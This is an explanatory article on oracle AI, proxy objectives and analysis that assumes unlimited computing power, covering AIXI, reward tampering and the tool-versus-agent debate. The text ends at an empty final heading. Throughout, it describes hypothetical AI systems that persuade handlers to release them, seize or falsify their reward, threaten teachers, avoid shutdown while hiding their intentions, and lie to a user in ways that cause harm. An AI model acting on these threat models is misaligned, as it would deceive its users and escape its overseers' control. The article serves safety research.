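# Oracle AI and unlimited computing power: why a system that only answers questions could be dangerous

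## What an oracle, an optimiser and an objective are

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It controls no machinery, spends no money, and is supposed to affect the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. Researchers took up the idea in the 2000s as a possible way to benefit from a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, without giving it the freedom to act. If the system could name a drug that cures a cancer, people could make and test the drug themselves.

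Critics reply that a system that only answers questions might still, with enough computing power, reshape the world in ways nobody asked for if its objective is missing or badly specified. They don't need to assume that the machine is conscious or hostile. Their argument is about what happens when a very powerful search uses a poor criterion. It depends on two notions from computer science, the optimiser and the objective, which people tend to blur when they talk about what a machine "wants".

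### Oracles, tools, genies and sovereigns

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual definition of an oracle AI, which is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". No physical machine strictly fits this definition because, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in *Dreams of friendliness* (2008), even a spinning hard drive moves things just outside the room, if only by the width of a neutron. A more workable definition is that an oracle AI is a system whose only intended effect on the world is its answers to questions.

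Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2012 paper, later compared oracles with other kinds of advanced AI in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2014) summarised that chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool processes information for a user and has no goals of its own, so it is not an agent. These categories overlap, since an oracle might be a tool or a rational agent whose makers have confined it to answering. Arbital's online reference entry *Oracle* classes oracles as genies, because answering a question is one way of carrying out a command. Bostrom argues that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ more in how people would try to control them than in what they could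 ultimately do.

An oracle doesn't have to be very intelligent. Bostrom gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is an oracle with superhuman ability in arithmetic. For this reason, Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, separate two uses of the word. A domain-specific oracle is a component that a larger AI system consults about one subject, and they count the computer algebra programs that solve integrals as primitive examples. In the other use, which is the one at issue in the safety debate, an oracle is a superintelligent system that takes questions on any subject and only answers them.

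In computability theory, "oracle" has a different meaning. It is a black box attached to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The box solves any instance of some fixed problem in a single step, even if no program can solve that problem, as with deciding for every program whether it eventually stops. The theory doesn't specify how the box works. An oracle AI is an ordinary program, however large, that runs on physical hardware and can be wrong, and the safety debate is about how it arrives at its answers. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry reasonably complains about the clash of terms, but the name is still in use.

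### Where the proposal came from

The idea of an oracle AI appeared in print before the name did. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer that could communicate with the outside only through a text interface. He warned that it might persuade its handlers to release it, and concluded that the choice of a top-level goal mattered more than confinement.

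By December 2005 the term was in use on a mailing list, where Michael Wilson described building an "Oracle" as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred option" might be too strong, but gave reasons to favour it. It seemed easier to specify the goal of answering questions, with simple constraints on what the system may change in the world, than Yudkowsky's more ambitious goal of remaking the world according to what humanity would want on reflection. An oracle's owners could also ask what would happen if they took an action, such as building a more ambitious AI, before taking it. Bostrom also noted that the constraints would have to stop the system from turning the universe into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute, and that the people who chose the questions would have a great deal of power. Wilson had warned in his message that anyone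 who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality, with the asker as the intermediary.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, posted on 30 August 2008, Yudkowsky describes the oracle as an idea that newcomers keep reinventing, usually with the remark that such a system would need no goals. He replies that finding good answers already takes a powerful optimisation process, and therefore a goal. He grants that somebody could build an oracle, but insists that "answer questions the way the programmers meant them, and otherwise leave the world alone" is itself a hard technical specification. A comment below the post, evidently his own, adds that Bostrom took the concept seriously enough to make it worth re-examining every year or so, and that the proper name would be "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders could not skip any of the theoretical work.

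The first long academic treatment of oracle AI was a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. It starts from the premise that machines can probably surpass human intelligence, and that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. Because the general problem of controlling such systems had proved harder than expected, the paper considers one restricted kind of AI and surveys ways to control it. Physical methods include locking the machine away and giving it no means of moving anything. Other methods limit its output, for instance to "yes" and "no", or reset it after every question so that it cannot work on its users over many answers. Its makers might also run it inside a simulated world and watch what it does there. The paper examines how to check an oracle's accuracy,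 how hard it is to program a system that only answers, and the weaknesses of its users. It is pessimistic about those users, arguing in a passage quoted by Sarma and Hay that "An advanced OAI can literally offer us the world", and altruism is no defence, because the offer can include an end to poverty and disease.

The paper concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remains potentially dangerous. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, which credits Bostrom with the name, paraphrases this as "probably" safer, which is slightly stronger than the abstract's wording.

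### Optimisers and objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Most of the later literature uses this definition. A planning program qualifies because it compares plans, and a learning algorithm qualifies because it compares settings of a model's parameters. Good performance alone does not show that something is an optimiser. A bottle cap is excellent at keeping water in a bottle, but it does no searching, because its designer had already searched for a shape that works.

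The objective is the criterion a search uses to score its options. Discussing oracles requires a wider sense of the term, in which the objective may be a line of code, a pattern learned from data, or something implied by how engineers trained the system.

Suppose a driver asks a route planner for the way to the airport, and the program's only criterion is travel time. It finds a motorway that takes 42 minutes, a toll tunnel that takes 39, and a single-track lane past a primary school that takes 37. It displays the lane, as it was designed to. Let *A* be the set of possible routes and let *U*(*a*) be the program's score for route *a*, here the negative of the travel time. The program returns the route *a\** in *A* with the highest *U*. The driver cares about a broader quantity *V*(*a*), which depends on time but also on tolls, on safety and on the children at the school. The route with the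 highest *U* need not have the highest *V*, and the program has no access to *V*.

Researchers call *U* a proxy objective, meaning the objective a system actually has, as opposed to what its designers want. Reward hacking is when a system scores high on the proxy in a way its designers did not want. The lane past the school is a mild case. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search selects for high scores, and one simple measure of it is the number of options compared. Yudkowsky describes the same quantity as how small a target a process can hit within a large space of possibilities. A planner that returns the best of 1,000 routes hits a target one thousandth the size of the whole space.

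Objectives also differ in what they score. The planner above scores a route by the travel time its map predicts. A second planner could instead score each possible message to the driver by how soon the driver actually arrives. A false warning that the flight leaves an hour earlier might score very well, because the driver would speed. This second planner has a consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes in the world and ignores how they came about. Both planners only answer questions, and a user who saw only their ordinary answers might be unable to tell them apart.

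### Three readings of "without specified goals"

An oracle "without specified goals" could be any of three machines, and arguments about one are often wrong when applied to another.

The phrase may mean that the system has no goal at all, which is what the newcomers in Yudkowsky's post have in mind. The LessWrong entry's taxonomy, which goes back to Luke Muehlhauser and an earlier draft by Daniel Dewey, distinguishes "True Oracular AIs", agents whose only goal is to give people the information they ask for, from "Oracular non-AIs", which compute outputs from inputs and have no goals. A predictor, which takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data, belongs to the second group. According to the entry, a system without goals is "by definition" not an AI. This settles only how the word is used, not whether anybody could build a goalless system that answers hard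 questions well. Grace lists that as a question for further research.

The system may instead have a goal that nobody wrote down. In machine learning, engineers write a training objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network until it scores well on that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* points out that the finished network may itself be an optimiser, with an objective of its own. The paper uses the term "inner alignment" for the problem of what that objective will be and how to align it. *Dreams of Friendliness* draws a parallel with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans by a single criterion, replication, and produced a species with drives of its own that has altered much of the Earth's land. Similarly, a route planner trained to get high ratings from drivers might score routes by how familiar they look, because familiar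 routes happened to get good ratings in the training data.

The objective may instead be a written goal that omits most of what matters. Bostrom's 2005 message gives an example: find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources of information, and print it on ten pages. This is much more careful than "answer the question" because it specifies the time, hardware, sources and length, but it has no term for what readers will do with the ten pages or whether they would be glad afterwards to have had them. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a far cruder example, the goal of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. In that thought experiment, the goal leads a superintelligence to convert first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

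### The argument in six premises

The case that an oracle could be dangerous runs as follows.

1. *Producing good answers takes powerful search.* Of all the texts a system could print in reply to a hard question, hardly any are correct and useful, and some process has to find them.
2. *The search has a criterion.* To prefer one candidate answer to another is to score them, so the system has an objective, whether or not anybody wrote it.
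3. *The criterion leaves things out.* It is a proxy, and it gives no weight to much of what people care about.
4. *Stronger search exploits the omissions.* As optimisation pressure rises, the options at the top of the ranking are more and more often ones that owe their score to something the designers failed to exclude.
5. *Answers, or the work of computing them, reach the world.* People act on answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the case of a self-fulfilling answer, a prediction that comes true because the system announced it. The computing, for its part, needs hardware and energy, and more of both would help with almost any question. That makes them instrumental goals, things worth pursuing because they serve many other goals.
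6. *The result can be catastrophic.* A powerful enough system, working through either channel, could do damage on the largest scale, up to the end of human life.

Premises 1 and 4 involve computing power, and so does the hardware in premise 5. Premises 2 and 3 are about the objective, and a faster machine alone does not make them true or false.

The three readings affect different steps of the argument. Someone who thinks a capable oracle could exist without a goal rejects premise 2, and the argument stops there. If training instilled the goal, premise 2 stands, but premise 3 becomes hard to check because there is no written goal to search for the omission. If the goal is written, people can read it, and the dispute is over how much a careful author could include.

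The argument needs at least one of the two channels in premise 5. Premises 1 to 4 could all be true of a machine that does no harm, if nobody read its answers or let it extend its hardware. Designers of safer oracles have worked on this step in particular. For example, one of the two designs in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) rewards the system only when no one sees its answer. Premise 6 is that catastrophe is possible. How likely it is depends on how much the objective omits and how hard the system searches.

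## Unlimited computing power as a thought experiment

When a real machine gives a bad answer, it is hard to tell whether it had the wrong objective or too little computing power. A route planner that recommends a dangerous lane may be using the wrong criterion, or it may have stopped searching before it found a better road. Theorists separate the two by imagining a computer with unlimited computing power, which can finish any well-defined finite calculation instantly. If a program still does the wrong thing on that computer, more speed or memory would not have helped, so either someone gave it the wrong objective or nobody knew how to specify the right one. AI safety researchers call this method unbounded analysis.

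Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even defining those problems is a challenge. A story on LessWrong, *what could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, unintentionally makes a similar point. In the story, God gives someone a machine that finishes any finite computation within a minute. The author abandoned the plot after failing to think of many interesting uses for the machine.

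### Chess as the model case

In the 1830s audiences paid to watch the Turk, an automaton that played chess and usually won. Edgar Allan Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published in April 1836, that a person must be hiding inside. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. In the passage that ExplorePAHistory reprints, he grants that gears could carry out a calculation, since each step follows with certainty from the one before. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows any one other", so he thought gears would have no fixed sequence to follow.

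In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a program that could play chess perfectly. The program lists every legal move in the current position, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards to the current position, assuming that each side always picks its best move. This shows which moves force a win or hold a draw.

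Nobody could run this program. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 10<sup>3</sup> possibilities for one move by each side and 10<sup>120</sup> variations over a 40-move game. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Poe was right that the enormous number of continuations makes chess difficult for a machine, but wrong to conclude that it makes chess impossible. Deep Blue, a practical machine, did not beat the world champion until 1997, and its designers needed several further ideas to build it.

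Because computing power is limited, Shannon's practical proposal for a chess program used a proxy for winning. The program would look a few moves ahead and score the position with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for mobility and weak pawns. This score can be misleading. In the middle of an exchange of queens, for example, White appears to be 9 points ahead even though Black is about to recapture. With unlimited computing power, the program would not need the formula, because the rules of chess define a win exactly and the program could search to the end of every game. More computing power corrects the error only because chess has these rules, and few of the questions people would want to ask an oracle come with rules that define success so exactly.

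### Searching through every program

The same brute force can write software. Suppose a postal service wants a program that reads handwritten addresses.

1. *Write the tests.* Staff photograph ten million envelopes and type out the address on each. They also write a test harness, a small program that runs a candidate on every photograph, compares its output with the typed address and counts the matches.
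2. *List the candidates.* The machine generates every possible program up to some length, say 100 megabytes. That is 800 million bits, so there are about 2<sup>800,000,000</sup> candidates, a number with some 240 million digits.
3. *Run them all.* Each candidate gets a fixed and very large number of steps. The limit is necessary because some programs run forever, and no general method can pick them all out in advance.
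4. *Return the shortest program that passes.* Between programs of equal length, the machine prefers the faster.

The preference for short programs is meant to exclude a candidate that just stores the ten million answers. If the test had too few envelopes, a program that stored the answers would be shorter than any program that could read handwriting, and it would be selected. The preference for speed, together with the limit on steps, should exclude programs that nobody could run on an ordinary computer afterwards.

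The harness is itself a program, and the candidates can interfere with it. In Python, a candidate can return a custom object instead of text and define what happens when other code checks whether that object equals something. Defining an object that equals everything takes only a few dozen characters. When the harness compares this object with the correct address, the result is "true" all ten million times, and the harness reports a perfect score. In C, a candidate could instead overwrite the memory where the harness keeps its count. Either trick is far shorter than a program that can read handwriting, so the machine returns one of them.

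The machine selects the fake without any intention to cheat or any understanding of what a postal service is. It ranks programs by the harness's report and by length, and the fake scores at least as well as an honest reader and is much shorter. A programmer who compared five handwritten candidates would almost certainly never encounter such a program, but a search through all programs is certain to include it. The staff could remove these two tricks by switching to a stricter language in which candidates cannot access the harness. But if the software that translates the language into machine instructions has a bug, the candidates also include every program that exploits it.

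A much weaker search produced a similar surprise in a real laboratory. In *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work, Soares (2015) recounts how Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution left the board's capacitors unused and instead turned the circuit tracks into a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation would have revealed the problem only if the simulation included radio waves, which nobody would have thought to include.

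Searching through programs works well when a problem has exact rules. The machine can find the strongest Go program by playing all candidates against one another, without any records of human games. To design an anti-ageing drug the same way, somebody would first have to write a simulation of the human body as complete as the rules of Go.

### AIXI

Program search needs its tests in advance. A more ambitious design learns about its surroundings while it acts in them. Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduced it in 2000, and it is now known as AIXI. It works in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for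 choosing an action in one line, which is easier to read in two parts. Let $e_i$ stand for the observation $o_i$ and the reward $r_i$ that arrive together in cycle $i$. The first part gives a weight $W$ to each possible course of the agent's life:

$$W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that might describe the agent's whole environment. $U$ stood for a score in the route-planner example, but here it is a universal machine, which can run any program. When $U$ runs $q$ on a sequence of actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it produces the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ that the agent would receive if $q$ described the environment correctly. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the record so far, so a program is permanently excluded once experience contradicts it. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and the weight of $q$ is $2^{-\ell(q)}$.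 Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

The second part uses these weights to choose the action for the current cycle $k$:

$$\text{action}_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, W$$

The bracket adds up the rewards from cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Each $\sum$ to its left averages over what the agent might observe next, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then, much as Shannon's search alternates between White's moves and Black's replies. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan.

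Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs fit the record. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a red button. The other is 12 bits long and predicts a reward of 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so the expected reward for pressing the red button is 0.8. If both programs predict 0.5 for a green button, AIXI presses the red button.

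AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. AIXI can still do badly in a single environment. Hutter imagines two worlds in which the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent punishment, and the action rewarded in one world is punished in the other. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in may choose wrongly, however much computing power it has.

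AIXI also requires more than unlimited computing power. Its sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and Yudkowsky (2015) notes that running it would take a halting oracle, a hypothetical black box that determines whether any given program will finish. An ordinary computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but it can never determine whether the guesses have settled.

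For this reason Hutter also designed AIXItl, which needs only finite computing power. Its user sets a maximum program length *l*, a maximum running time *t* per cycle, and a maximum length for mathematical proofs. The programs are now candidate agents, and each must output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to the maximum length and keeps the programs no longer than *l* that are proved never to overestimate their own reward. In every cycle it runs each of these programs for up to *t* steps, rates any that fail to finish at zero, and carries out the action of the program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these justified estimates, as any program within the limits that has a proof that it never overestimates its reward.

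AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup>. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is roughly 10<sup>301</sup>, and the search for proofs takes still more computing time. AIXItl excludes even a program that acts well if no proof justifies its estimate. Hutter accepted this restriction because, without the proofs, AIXItl would follow whichever program printed the largest number, which is the same problem the postal service had.

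### Why AIXI would take over its reward

The proofs protect the choice between programs but not the reward, which comes from outside. Soares illustrates the danger with a box that displays a picture and some questions about it, waits for answers, scores them for accuracy and then starts again. He says programmers already know in principle how to write software that would become extremely good at this, and that the software would be a bounded version of AIXI. The same goes for a box that asks questions about a conversation. An oracle might be trained in a similar way.

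Soares adds the condition that the box must be indestructible. AIXI treats every hypothesis as a program that predicts the score after a given series of actions, and it never examines how the score comes about. Because even an excellent answerer makes mistakes, any series of actions that opens the box and alters it to print the top score every time would score higher than honest answering, and an exhaustive search would find it. The formula doesn't penalize this, since it contains rewards but no term for correct answers. The agent does need some way to reach the box, such as a robot arm or a person willing to follow its instructions.

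*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises Ring and Orseau's quantitative version of the argument. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own observations. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let the maximum reward per cycle be 1. An agent that tries to use the box can expect a reward of at least *P*. An agent that behaves honestly can expect at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), where *r* < 1 is the average reward for honest work in a world that contains the box. For *r* = 0.9, using the box is the better choice once *P* exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. The agent can bring *P* as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, so a reward maximiser that finds the box will use it. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because false observations teach it nothing.

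Hutter was less worried about reward tampering. In 2003 he wrote that AIXI might hack its reward feedback but would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. His 2012 article also answers "likely no" and refers readers to Ring and Orseau. He did, however, expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to manipulate or threaten its human teachers for more reward. The comparison with drugs works only if tampering shortens the agent's life. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent planning to tamper would also make sure that nobody could switch it off, and would hide its intentions until then. If so, the risk of long-term damage would only lead the agent to delay tampering until it was safe from shutdown.

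### A Jupiter-sized computer and a request for diamond

One response is to give up on reward and tell the machine directly what to bring about. Soares tests this with a deliberately simple goal, making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. He asks how programmers would give this goal to a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. They do not care how it makes the diamond or what it takes apart to get the carbon.

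Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the goal very precisely. A carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. It counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in that state, measured in the way relativity requires. This definition avoids the objection that human values are too complicated to write down.

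A program for the task has to model the world, predict the results of different plans, and rank those results by how much diamond they contain. The computer can do part of this by brute force. It can try every program up to some length, keep those that fit its sensor readings, and use them to predict future readings. That would be enough if the makers wanted only a high number from a sensor. They could attach a diamond detector and maximise its output, but the detector would again be a destructible box, and feeding it false signals would be easier than making diamond.

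To maximise diamond itself, the computer must count the carbon atoms in each future it predicts. But the programs found by brute force are opaque, and one of them might predict every sensor reading perfectly without containing anything labelled "carbon". Soares says that nobody knows how to produce models that can be inspected in this way, even by brute force, and that the kinds of prediction and ranking this goal requires remain unsolved.

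The difficulty gets worse as the computer learns. It may begin by modeling the world as atoms, then as protons, neutrons and electrons, and later as quantum fields. The makers wrote their definition in terms of atoms, so it has to be translated correctly each time the model changes. Researchers call this the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the list of things that exist according to a model. Arbital describes an easier version of the task, in which the computer is outside the universe and never has to reason about itself, and suggests that ontology identification would then be the main remaining obstacle.

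An oracle's designers face a similar gap when they ask for true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, but training can use only data and people's judgements of the answers.

### Objections to the method

Soares uses the history of chess programming to defend analysis that assumes unlimited computing power. Shannon's chess program was useless in practice, but later programmers learned from it what they were approximating. Someone who understood machine chess only as well as Poe did could not have begun to write a practical program. Soares argues that researchers who cannot say how they would solve a problem with a computer the size of Jupiter are probably missing a basic idea and are not ready to design a practical solution.

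Even people who favour this method concede that assuming unlimited computing power can remove the part that made a problem hard. Suppose a theorist wants to know how an AI system could trust a successor it has designed. With unlimited computing power, the system might simulate the successor and see everything it will do. This works only if the first system is larger than the second, but the interesting case is a successor at least as capable as its designer. The simulation does not show the theorist how to trust a system without knowing everything it will do.

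In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) offers a rule for when such arguments hold. Wentworth explains that computing power and data are growing quickly, so it makes sense to treat them as cheap and concentrate on whatever they cannot fix. Someone planning to drive from New York to Los Angeles doesn't worry about petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car the charging points might determine the route. Wentworth treats the assumption of unlimited computing power and data as problem relaxation, the removal of a constraint. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem can never be harder. The failure of one unlimited algorithm therefore proves little, since the designer could use another. A problem is a good candidate for being hard when nobody knows how to solve it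 even with unlimited computing power and data.

By this rule, the diamond problem is stronger evidence than the corrupted harness or the tampered box, because Soares knew of no algorithm that would solve it. The postal service could avoid the corrupted harness by changing its programming language, and a designer could avoid the tampered box by having the agent pursue something other than reward.

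Other critics argue that thinking about vast computers makes the problem harder. A machine with unlimited power would model the far future in full detail, so its makers would have to state a goal over an astronomically complicated range of outcomes. A limited machine would switch between several rough models, and the puzzle of what happens to "carbon" in the one true model might never come up. Wentworth's point about relaxation, that nobody has to use all the computing available, answers the claim about difficulty in principle but not the more modest complaint that the assumption misdirects research. The evidence on that complaint is mixed. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of the universal prediction inside AIXI. They also acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and current practice, and say that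 the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

AIXI has another defect that more computing power cannot fix, because it treats itself as separate from its world. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact description of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises when two such agents meet, since each is part of an environment that the other cannot represent. In the standard illustration, the anvil problem, an agent whose model has no place for itself has no reason to expect that dropping an anvil on its own hardware will end its thinking. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn such criticisms into theorems about a close variant of AIXI. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective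 on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead treats the agent as a computation that its environment carries out.

AIXI has no exact model of the computer it runs on. In the case against oracles, this matters most for premise 5, that a system may seek more hardware, because a system could deliberately seek or protect hardware only if it had some idea of its own computer. AIXI's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to that premise, although it remains a good guide to how exhaustive search maximises a reward.

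## Whether a system that only answers questions has goals

The case against oracles assumes that good answers require powerful search and that a search needs a criterion. People who find oracles reassuring usually reject the second assumption. They picture a machine that calculates and prints answers but has no preferences about what happens, and so has no reason to deceive its users. Much of the disagreement arises because "goal" can mean anything from a rule for ranking answers to a plan for changing the world.

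### Why good answers need steering

Yudkowsky's argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* depends on good answers being rare. There are nearly 10<sup>716</sup> strings of 500 lower-case letters and spaces. Even if 10<sup>100</sup> of them were correct and useful answers to a question, a machine that printed such strings at random would print one about once in 10<sup>616</sup> attempts. If a machine regularly prints good answers, something has steered it towards them.

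Before it can answer a hard question, an oracle has to decide what to learn, which parts of its data matter and which method of calculation to try. Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to have improved its own code many times, each time choosing among possible changes, most of which would make it worse. An oracle therefore needs goals "in order to decide how to think", and the goal of answering questions produces subgoals such as finding efficient methods and acquiring information.

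He thinks people miss this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but they could answer only because someone had bought the watch, they had learned in infancy to turn their head, and natural selection had shaped their brain over a very long time. People leave all of that out when they use their own minds as the model for a machine answering a question.

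The argument shows that selection took place, but not when or where. A calculator's correct answers are also a tiny fraction of its possible outputs, but its engineers did the selecting when they designed the circuit, and the finished device doesn't compare answers. Engineers can't build in answers to questions that nobody has solved, so some search must happen during training or while the system runs, and it must rank some candidates above others. That is enough for premises 1 and 2 if "criterion" means a way of ranking answers, but it doesn't follow that the criterion concerns anything beyond the answer.

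Some people accept that an oracle needs a goal and propose to forbid everything else. The system would receive a score of minus infinity for any effect on the world other than through its answers. Yudkowsky replies that even a spinning hard drive breaks this rule, and that chaotic processes such as the weather can amplify its tiny disturbance into a large one. Every option then scores minus infinity, and the rule no longer favours any of them. Forbidding only large effects doesn't help while the penalty stays infinite. If an option has a value *U* and a probability *p* of a forbidden effect, its expected score is

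$$(1-p)\,U + p\,(-\infty) = -\infty$$

for every *p* above zero, however small. Designers would need a finite penalty and a definition of which effects count. The objection defeats an absolute ban, but it leaves open whether a more careful limit could work.

### The tool AI objection

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for a machine without goals in the 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute, which later became MIRI, had asked for donations, arguing that advanced AI would pursue a goal and that the goal had to be right. Karnofsky objected that most software doesn't work like that. Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking the driver wouldn't raise any score the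 program computes, because it doesn't score what the driver does.

Karnofsky describes the difference between an agent and a tool as one line of code. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool displays *A*, its likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well. Since neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to maximise *P*, Karnofsky calls it a category error to say that the tool "wants" *P*. He distinguishes such a tool from two other conceptions of an oracle: a hostile agent locked in a box, and an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful.

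He also answers the point about learning. If more data would improve the calculation, a tool can print a recommendation to collect it, and people can decide whether to do so. A tool that improves its own code could stop after a set number of rounds and output a new tool.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that the two steps leave out how a planner finds good actions. In an earlier discussion, Karnofsky had written the tool as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best. Real planners cannot try every action. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's cube, but it took about thirty years of research and the invention of new algorithms to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outperformed people on problems like this would also have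 to do original computer science, and its answers would depend on the shortcuts it had found as well as on *P*.

The reporting step causes more trouble. The chess computer Deep Blue could explain a pawn move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planner might be unable to explain, in a way a person could check, why a DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer. The natural remedy is to require understandable explanations. The program must then predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs and choose an explanation on that basis, which means it scores its answers by their effect on a person.

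Yudkowsky repeats, in simplified form, a reader's example of how a question-answering program could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient believes this and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If explanations were scored by how good the outcome is instead of how accurate the patient's beliefs are, the program could lie whenever a lie led to an outcome it rated highly.

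Karnofsky and Yudkowsky are each right about a different kind of machine. Karnofsky's tool has no reason to manipulate anyone as long as it displays its results in a fixed template, as a map does. Yudkowsky shows that a fixed template may be useless for the hardest questions, and that the obvious improvement, optimising answers for their effect on the reader, gives the tool a reason to manipulate. The dispute is then over how useful answers can be without that optimisation.

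### Why people turn tools into agents

A safe tool offers little protection if its owners soon turn it into an agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, partly for economic reasons. If human review takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, making the program infinitely fast can at most double the overall speed, so going faster requires removing the reviewer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

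Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at answering. Medical researchers who choose each measurement based on earlier results can often end a trial sooner than those who follow a fixed plan. Neural networks improve when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because a tool is an agent that takes no action except to communicate. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

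*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could itself recommend being made into an agent. Someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool, which may be better at carrying out plans than anything else its owner has. The best plan may therefore be to put the tool in charge.

None of this shows that a tool has goals while it remains a tool. The economic argument is about the tool's owners. Gwern's examples from machine learning show that strong systems make many internal choices, which supports premise 1. But a network can choose which pixels to examine without considering what its user will do with the answer.

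### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

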